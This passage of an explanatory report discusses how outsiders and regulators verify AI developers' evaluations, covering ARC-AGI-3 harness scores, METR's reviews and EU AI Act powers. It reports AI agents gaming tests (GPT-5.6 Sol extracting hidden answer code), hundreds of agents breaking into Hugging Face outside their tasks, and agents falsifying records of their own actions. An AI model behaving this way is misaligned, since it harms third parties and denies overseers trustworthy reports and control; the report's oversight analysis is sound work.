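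LMArena's September 2025 policy update introduced a public log of changes to its methods, but the leaderboard still lists only generally available models. Singh's team had asked LMArena to go further by limiting private variants, for example to three at a time, and permanently publishing every score. Even publishing just the number of variants would help, because readers could then estimate roughly how much luck had raised a score. LMArena has that number for every developer, much as the FDA knew about the antidepressant trials that doctors never saw.

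### One model, two scores

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human testers, so a model that finishes a game with too many actions does not get full marks. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public ones.

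In July, OpenAI complained about the set-up because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, which seemed too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

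This criticism is reasonable, and anyone with access to the model and the public games can check it. But OpenAI looked for a fault because the score was low. A developer has much less reason to examine a set-up that inflates its model's score, so developers' corrections will tend to raise scores.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize tested the model both ways on unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The table rounds the costs to the nearest $100.

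| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

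ARC Prize uses the same Standard set-up for every developer's model so that it can compare them on equal terms. The model receives all the information it needs to solve a game, but only what it selects for its notes carries over. The Provider Adapter instead uses the memory features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, these keep the hidden reasoning between moves and compact long histories, as OpenAI had recommended in July. This set-up measures how well the model and its developer's software work together, which is closer to what a customer buys.

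The software affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort in the Standard set-up. The 99.9% is also the best of six results, but reporting the best makes little difference here because the six average 98.3%.

### Which figure travelled

The opening of OpenAI's launch text, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the higher score, 99.9%, and presents it as saturating the benchmark. OpenAI also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. Kamradt mentions that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, a result that also came from the Provider Adapter.

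Some of the coverage was careful. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, put the Standard result first, and the software writer Simon Willison gave both scores with their costs. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that the most widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, against Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard set-up. TNW admitted it had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

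On the Standard set-up, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The mismatched comparison added a further 37 points to Astra's gain, but those points came from changing the test. There is no exact comparison for the adapter, since OpenAI ran Sol with similar settings only on the public games.

Astra scored 99.9% with help that its lower-scoring rivals did not have, so the score alone may mislead readers about how far ahead it is. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% on the official leaderboard, reached 99.95% with Strands Agents' software. The claim comes from a company advertising its product and would need an independent run on the unpublished games to confirm it. If it holds up, good software can raise other models' scores just as high.

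A reader who sees only 62.7% makes the opposite mistake and underestimates what Astra can do in ordinary use. This matters for safety as well as for sales, because testing a model without its memory could also make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is. The two scores measure different things, as did Relenza's separate results for all patients and for infected patients, and a company can mislead readers by publicising one score without saying what it measures. ARC Prize has promised to report both scores from now on, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two set-ups separately.

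### How outsiders could check, and what they still cannot see

ARC Prize owned the games, ran the model itself and kept the results of every run, so it could change the set-up and measure the difference without asking OpenAI for data. This resembles a regulator running its own trial, which drug regulators almost never do because trials take years and need patients. A full set of Astra's runs cost less than $50,000. The records of earlier runs also helped OpenAI, whose staff found the problem with the reasoning by studying Sol's attempts.

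Singh's team had a harder task because only LMArena and the developers had the private scores. The team could use the Arena's public records, a share of the data on Cohere's own models, and anonymous models' responses about themselves.

Neither check covers the tests that a developer runs on its own computers. OpenAI could have tried any number of versions of Astra on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games before choosing one to release, and nobody outside the company would know. ARC Prize limits the benefit of such practice by scoring models on unpublished games. Developers run and report many other benchmarks themselves, and outsiders often see only the final score, not how many versions, prompts or set-ups the developer tried or which benchmarks it did not report.

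Research on model and system cards can show which subjects developers leave out. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the proceedings of a large machine-learning conference in 2026, compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 248 later sources, 211 of them written entirely by outsiders. It scored how well each document covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data.

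The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had shrunk over time. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance between groups of people more broadly and rigorously. But only the developer can say with authority where its training data came from, what its model cost or how it treated its data workers. In interviews, developers told the team that they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped to sell the product or a rule required them.

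These gaps do not prove selective reporting in the sense used for drug trials, because a card that gives no result on bias may come from a developer that ran the test and disliked the result, or from one that never ran it. For antidepressants, Turner could tell the two apart by using the FDA's files. A comparable study of AI models would need a list of the tests each developer had run, which developers do not publish.

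## METR: outside evaluators admitted by the developer

Some developers let a few outsiders see more than model cards and leaderboards. The best documented case is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own and whether they could escape their developers' control. METR does not take payment from developers for its assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months.

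### From the finished model to the company's own records

What METR could check has depended on what each developer gave it.

| What the developer gives | What the reviewer can check | Example from METR's work |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | How the model does on the reviewer's own tests | OpenAI's o3, 2025 |
| The model's full reasoning as well | How the model reached its answers, and whether it cheated | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
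| Unredacted internal reports | Whether the developer's argument holds once the hidden passages are restored | Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 and 2026 |
| Records of the developer's own runs | What models did when no outsider was testing them | Hugging Face incident, August 2026 |
| Access like an employee's | Which tests and records exist in the first place | Anthropic, from October 2026 |

At the first and oldest level of access, an outside evaluator runs its own tests and keeps the run-level data, as ARC Prize did with Astra, but learns nothing about the tests the developer ran. OpenAI said in a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the release candidates.

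Anthropic went further in 2025, when it gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a pilot report on sabotage risk, with other material. Anthropic argued in the report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. METR agreed with this assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

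METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places. Two months later, it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what the reviewers had seen: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

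The public can learn from such a review whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion. But an unredacted report is still the developer's account of its own tests, much like a sponsor's clinical study report.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows what a reviewer can learn from individual runs. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). It also supplied the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before it acts), a guide to OpenAI's own test set-up, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

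METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. It does not measure how long the model can keep running. METR gives the model software tasks of very different lengths and finds the point at which its success rate falls to 50%.

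Sol often cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. It then scored the runs in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval |
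|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | More than 270 | Not given |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

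A small invented example shows how a few runs can have so much influence. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that take a person 4 hours and honestly solves seven. It also attempts ten 16-hour tasks, honestly solving three, failing four and cheating on three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 70% to 30% and passes 50% at about 8 hours, which is halfway on a scale where each step doubles the task length. If cheating counts as success, the rate falls only to 60%, so the analyst has to extend the line beyond the longest task, and it reaches 50% at 64 hours. Discarding the three runs leaves three successes in seven and a horizon of about 11 hours.

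Discarding did more harm in the real evaluation because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for locating the limit. That is why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work.

A reader with only the final score cannot see any of this. A list of passed and failed tasks would not help, because a successful cheat passes the automatic scoring. Somebody has to examine the transcript to find out how the model got its answer. Without altering any records, a developer could therefore report 270 hours by relying on automatic scoring or 11.3 by counting cheating as failure, and readers would not know that the other figure existed.

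Drug statisticians face a similar choice when patients drop out of a trial, and their analysis plan sets the rule in advance. METR also had a rule set in advance, which gave a result of 11.3 hours. It still refused to call that figure or either of the others a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, because the result depended too heavily on which runs METR had recognised as cheating. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The 11.3 hours could be too high if METR missed some cheating, or too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly instead of cheating.

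METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below even the lower "High" level. METR based its conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on OpenAI's summary of other benchmark scores, because its own measurement had failed.

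The cheating gave METR some reassurance. Sol misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI reported incidents from its internal use of the model, so METR thought the company would probably notice worse tendencies too. This reasoning may not hold for later models. A later model that misbehaves less may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection, and METR wrote that tests before release cannot show which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

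### Six days with the Hugging Face records

OpenAI opened some of those systems' records a month later. In July 2026, AI agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) broke into the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. They describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

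OpenAI first invited METR's evaluators for two days, from 29 to 31 July, and then for two more two-day visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and a copy of a message board the agents had used, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves or run the main model involved in the incident, which OpenAI had since closed off.

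The extra visits gave the team a fuller set of transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way covers the attackers much better than the other agents. The team pointed out the gap, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, some of which were also in the first set. To test whether this was enough, the team took 100 messages at random and looked for the run that had produced each one. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Duke's doctors had no comparable second record for checking the files that GSK gave them on rosiglitazone.

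The team established from these records that about 1,200 agents had communicated, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model and the rest were copies of Sol. The agents' reasoning indicated that they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, not to steal the answers, and that they took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their tasks. If OpenAI had only summarised these findings, outsiders would have had to take its word for them, especially on motive, because the main evidence for that is the reasoning in individual runs.

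In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The cases the team found were small and obvious experiments, but the team could not rule out better-hidden ones. Clinical data do not share this weakness, because a patient may misreport a symptom but cannot rewrite the case report form.

The team also had too little time to read everything. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have about eight minutes for each of 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. The team therefore had copies of Sol do most of the analysis. The copies made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for one chart, and the team sometimes took a long time to notice them. Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and the team could not rule out that it had given a misleading account. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"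 doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites this reliance on AI as a reason to doubt that the study was complete. The criticism is fair, and Wijk and colleagues made it first, but they could not have covered the material in the time they had without AI.

The agreed scope of the investigation left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR itself had listed the first and third questions as part of a thorough investigation, which it thought could take weeks or months.

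### Who sets the terms

In both of these reviews, OpenAI decided which outside evaluators to admit. METR charged nothing, but its incident team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models and could not have processed the data without it.

OpenAI also had some control over publication. METR tested Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. They had informally agreed to check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI could redact anything not already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details about how the main model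 was trained and used. The team won the right to describe the terms of its work and to state at the top of the report whether anything important had been redacted.

OpenAI allowed both documents to be published, though neither is flattering to the company. This is good evidence of how it used its power in those two cases, but it doesn't tell us about reviews that a developer might block. Readers of medical journals faced the same problem with the unpublished antidepressant trials.

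A developer can also decline to invite an evaluator again. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators are independent only if they can choose what to test, run the tests, publish the results and continue their work without anyone's approval. The researchers studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that those that designed their own tests but did not control the necessary computers, funding and model access were at most partly independent. METR has its own tests and money, but it needs the developer for access to unreleased models.

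The UK AI Security Institute is a publicly funded government body, but it depends on developers in much the same way as METR. OpenAI named both among the outside testers it worked with in 2025. That year, an international network of such institutes ran joint tests of AI agents. Britain and Singapore led the work, and Adan and colleagues found that the institutes in charge of each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated data, but no document shows that it ran a model. An institute that runs the models can hold the transcripts and use them to rescore the results, as METR did with Sol. Companies still give the British institute access by agreement, and it has no general legal right to their internal records.

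### The September pledges

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to let outsiders work inside the company, and on 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman spoke of "employee-like access". At the end of the month both companies, with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed a voluntary White House document. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), it includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

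*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the British evaluator Apollo Research, gives the technical argument for such access. Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Those tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the finished model also gives little evidence of whether the company properly monitors its internal use.

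Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an outside evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. METR will publish its risk assessments. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security consultant, Jacob Krell, who doubts that a team of six can audit such a company and expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with paperwork.

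OpenAI took longer. In September it published principles for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a result that is only embarrassing. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That would hamper an evaluator who depends on interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

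On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The table compares them with Anthropic's two main arrangements. The details of OpenAI's four come largely from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Terms |
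|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six people, employee-like access, METR publishes |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Safety practices | Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months, access limited by topic |
| METR | OpenAI | Model behaviour and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
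| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Depending on the task, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models. This is far more access than METR had for Sol, but less than an employee has. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI often approves the team's members and the staff they may interview, and it can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

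Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. Apollo did, however, secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn about some of the gaps.

### What voluntary access can and cannot achieve

Voluntary access is fast. The incident team arrived at OpenAI 16 days after the period it was investigating and published its findings four weeks later. The Cochrane group waited about four years for Roche's study reports on Tamiflu, and the second judgement of the rosiglitazone trial took nearly three years. Staff can also explain how they built a dataset more easily when the company has invited the reviewers, which matters when nobody outside the company knows what records exist. METR supports trying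 out reviews informally before adding the friction of formal oversight, and both its methods and its access improved from one review to the next.

However, the developer decides which models, incidents and questions to open to review, just as sponsors decided which drug trials Siebert's team could check. A company with a serious problem can offer a narrow review, or none. Written safety policies give outsiders little basis for demanding more. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, independent oversight was largely absent, and many important commitments used phrases such as "may consider". The scores involve judgement and predate the September pledges, though those pledges are only promises.

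Reviewers' need to be invited back can also influence what they write. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they need good relations with developers and did not want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They say these concerns affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, but readers cannot compare the published report with the one they would have written without it.

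## What the law lets regulators see of AI evaluations

METR sees what a developer agrees to show it, but a regulator with legal powers can demand more and punish a refusal. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the widest such powers in AI to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Some American states have passed narrower laws, and the US federal government tests models by agreement with their developers.

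The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to document how they trained and tested a model and what the tests found. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that concern the Commission, including chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

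### Documents first, then the model

Article 91 of the Act lets the European Commission request the documents a developer must keep and any other information needed to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines. The developer must answer, and remains responsible if its lawyers give wrong information on its behalf.

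"Any additional information" is broad enough to include transcripts of individual test runs, if the Commission needs them to judge compliance. But the Commission must know or suspect that the transcripts exist and then ask for them, whereas an FDA reviewer finds the patient data already in the application.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can help the Commission decide what to ask. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a guide to the Act, the panel can propose a request for information if a third of its members agree, though the AI Office may reject the proposal.

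The Commission can also test a model itself. Under Article 92, the AI Office may do so either to judge compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a formal alert from the panel. It must first consult a board of the member states' representatives. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API (the interface other software uses to run the model) or by other means.

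The Commission filled in the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which has applied since 10 August 2026. The access it demands must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and may include:

- the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training;
- the computers that run it;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is working;
- any access that the developer's own employees have.

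The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This is useful because a developer that read the evaluators' questions could train its next model on them, as developers could with visitors' questions on Chatbot Arena.

These powers go beyond the FDA's in one respect. A drug reviewer can rerun the statistics but not the trial, while the AI Office could give a model the same tasks again with different software, time limits or instructions. It could have produced both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores itself. But a new test would not show what the developer found in its earlier ones. For that, the Commission needs the developer's records, either through Article 91 or through evaluators who have the same access to them as the developer's employees.

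The regulation also requires the Commission, when judging an outside expert's independence, to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether it has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer under review can object to an expert, giving reasons, but cannot veto the choice. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have all made agreements with developers recently. The regulation does not automatically exclude such groups, but the Commission may find that the most experienced evaluators also have the most ties to developers.

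### What a refusal costs

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, gives incomplete or misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation.

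Before the Commission can fine a developer, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In an emergency, it can act sooner and keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and, at first sight, a breach of the Act. Under Article 93, it can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that a structured dialogue normally comes before such an order, and that the Commission can make any promises the developer offers binding.

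The FDA rarely needs penalties like these to get data, because a sponsor cannot sell its drug until the review is over. An AI developer can already be selling its model when the Commission asks it questions, so it has much less to lose from delay.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out what a good evaluation report contains, which the Act does not. Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, and signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

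A developer that has signed the safety chapter must send the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model with systemic risk. It can get up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim version. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and describes its evaluations and their results. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires some, while the public gets at most a summary.

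The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which for an agent means records of individual runs. These samples are the closest equivalent in European AI law to the patient data in a drug application. Five samples can show what a test looked like but are too few to check its score. If a model cheated in 5% of its runs, five random runs would have only a 23% chance of including one where it cheated. With 100 runs, the chance would be over 99%. The AI Office can request a larger sample, and would need one for a model that cheats as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

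The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer searched early enough and found nobody suitable. The developer must attach any reports the evaluators wrote, or explain why there were none. The exception for unsuccessful searches could become a loophole if few groups count as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications.

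The AI Office still mostly learns about evaluations from the companies that ran them. An open letter to EU leaders in November, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), objected that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. European drug regulators faced a similar problem when their pilot with raw data showed that they had too few programmers and statisticians.

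### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. (Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* by Borak (2026) had already reported them on the 26th.) The letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems under the Act, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, but Article 91 obliges developers of general-purpose models to reply.

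Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One had little to do with evaluations and went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and were not in informal talks with the AI Office. The other asked about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world.

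She did not name the companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the investigation to the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites the Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. If that is right, the AI Office could then compel the companies to provide more, which METR could not have done.

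In November Virkkunen said the companies had replied to the first requests and the AI Office was analysing their answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. Uuk adds that it asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

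The companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said these did not give the Commission an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Without a list of tests like the one the FDA gets from trial protocols, a regulator cannot easily tell which records to demand.

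Virkkunen also described outside testing as an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but only the Code requires them to use outside testers. The Commission would therefore find it easier to win a dispute over outside testing against a company that had signed the Code than against Meta, which did not sign.

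By early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. This affects how much the Commission can see of developers' evaluations, since many take place before release. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that, because of this exemption, the Act does not cover the summer's incidents. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of an unreleased model, so the argument is serious in OpenAI's case.

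At least two replies are possible. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, in which case the developer would have breached its duty to manage risk, whether or not the test itself was covered. The Commission could also argue that a test becomes a test in real-world conditions when its agents attack a real company, even if OpenAI meant to run it only in the laboratory. No court has ruled on either argument.

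The exemption matters less for a model that the developer later sells. The developer must then document how it tested the model and what the results were, and the Commission can request that documentation. Regulators may have the most trouble getting records of models that a company uses internally and never releases. US drug law avoids this gap, because sponsors must notify the FDA of trials even if the drug never reaches the market.

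### What American states require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and security details but must describe what they removed and why.

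SB 53 does reach some models that are never released. Roughly every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The law bans false or misleading statements about such risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is 0.002%. SB 53 gives the state no general right to demand transcripts or test a model, so officials could find it difficult to prove that a summary was misleading unless an employee came forward. (The law protects employees who do.)

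AB 1405, also in California, provides for a register of AI auditors. A register can make auditors easier to find and hold to account, but a registered auditor still needs access to a developer's records. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and provides for annual independent audits from 2028. How much the auditors find will depend on what they see. An auditor who saw only final scores, for example, would have missed the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs.

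New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced at the signing that large developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess developers and publish a report each year. Like California, New York will rely heavily on what developers write about themselves.

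### Federal tests without a right of access

A 2026 executive order on frontier AI set up a process for the federal government to evaluate advanced models before wide release. The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as a licensing system. Government testers, like METR, therefore depend on what a developer agrees to provide.

The government's other powers can make the choice less free. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, when Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the rule so hard to apply that it shut the models down, and Fable was unavailable for weeks. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials beforehand and that they had assured it the model was safe.

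The Cato Institute concludes that the voluntary process is a disguised licensing system and that companies that refuse tests will probably face retaliation. The episode supports the first claim better than the second. Anthropic says it had cooperated, so the case suggests that passing a test gave a developer no protection, not that the government punishes refusal. The institute opposes approval systems in general, but its complaint about secrecy is fair. It found no report of an expert evaluation behind the export controls and no public standard for what makes a model too dangerous to release. By contrast, when the FDA approves a drug, outsiders can usually read its reviewers' reasons.

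The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so its pledge of outside review gives auditors no legal right to see records that a company wants to keep private.

### The powers compared

A dash marks a question that has no answer in practice yet, because the first Illinois audits are more than a year away and New York's law has not taken effect.

| Law or arrangement | Before or after release | Summaries or run-level data | All evaluations or selected ones | May the reviewer rerun tests? | Are findings published? |
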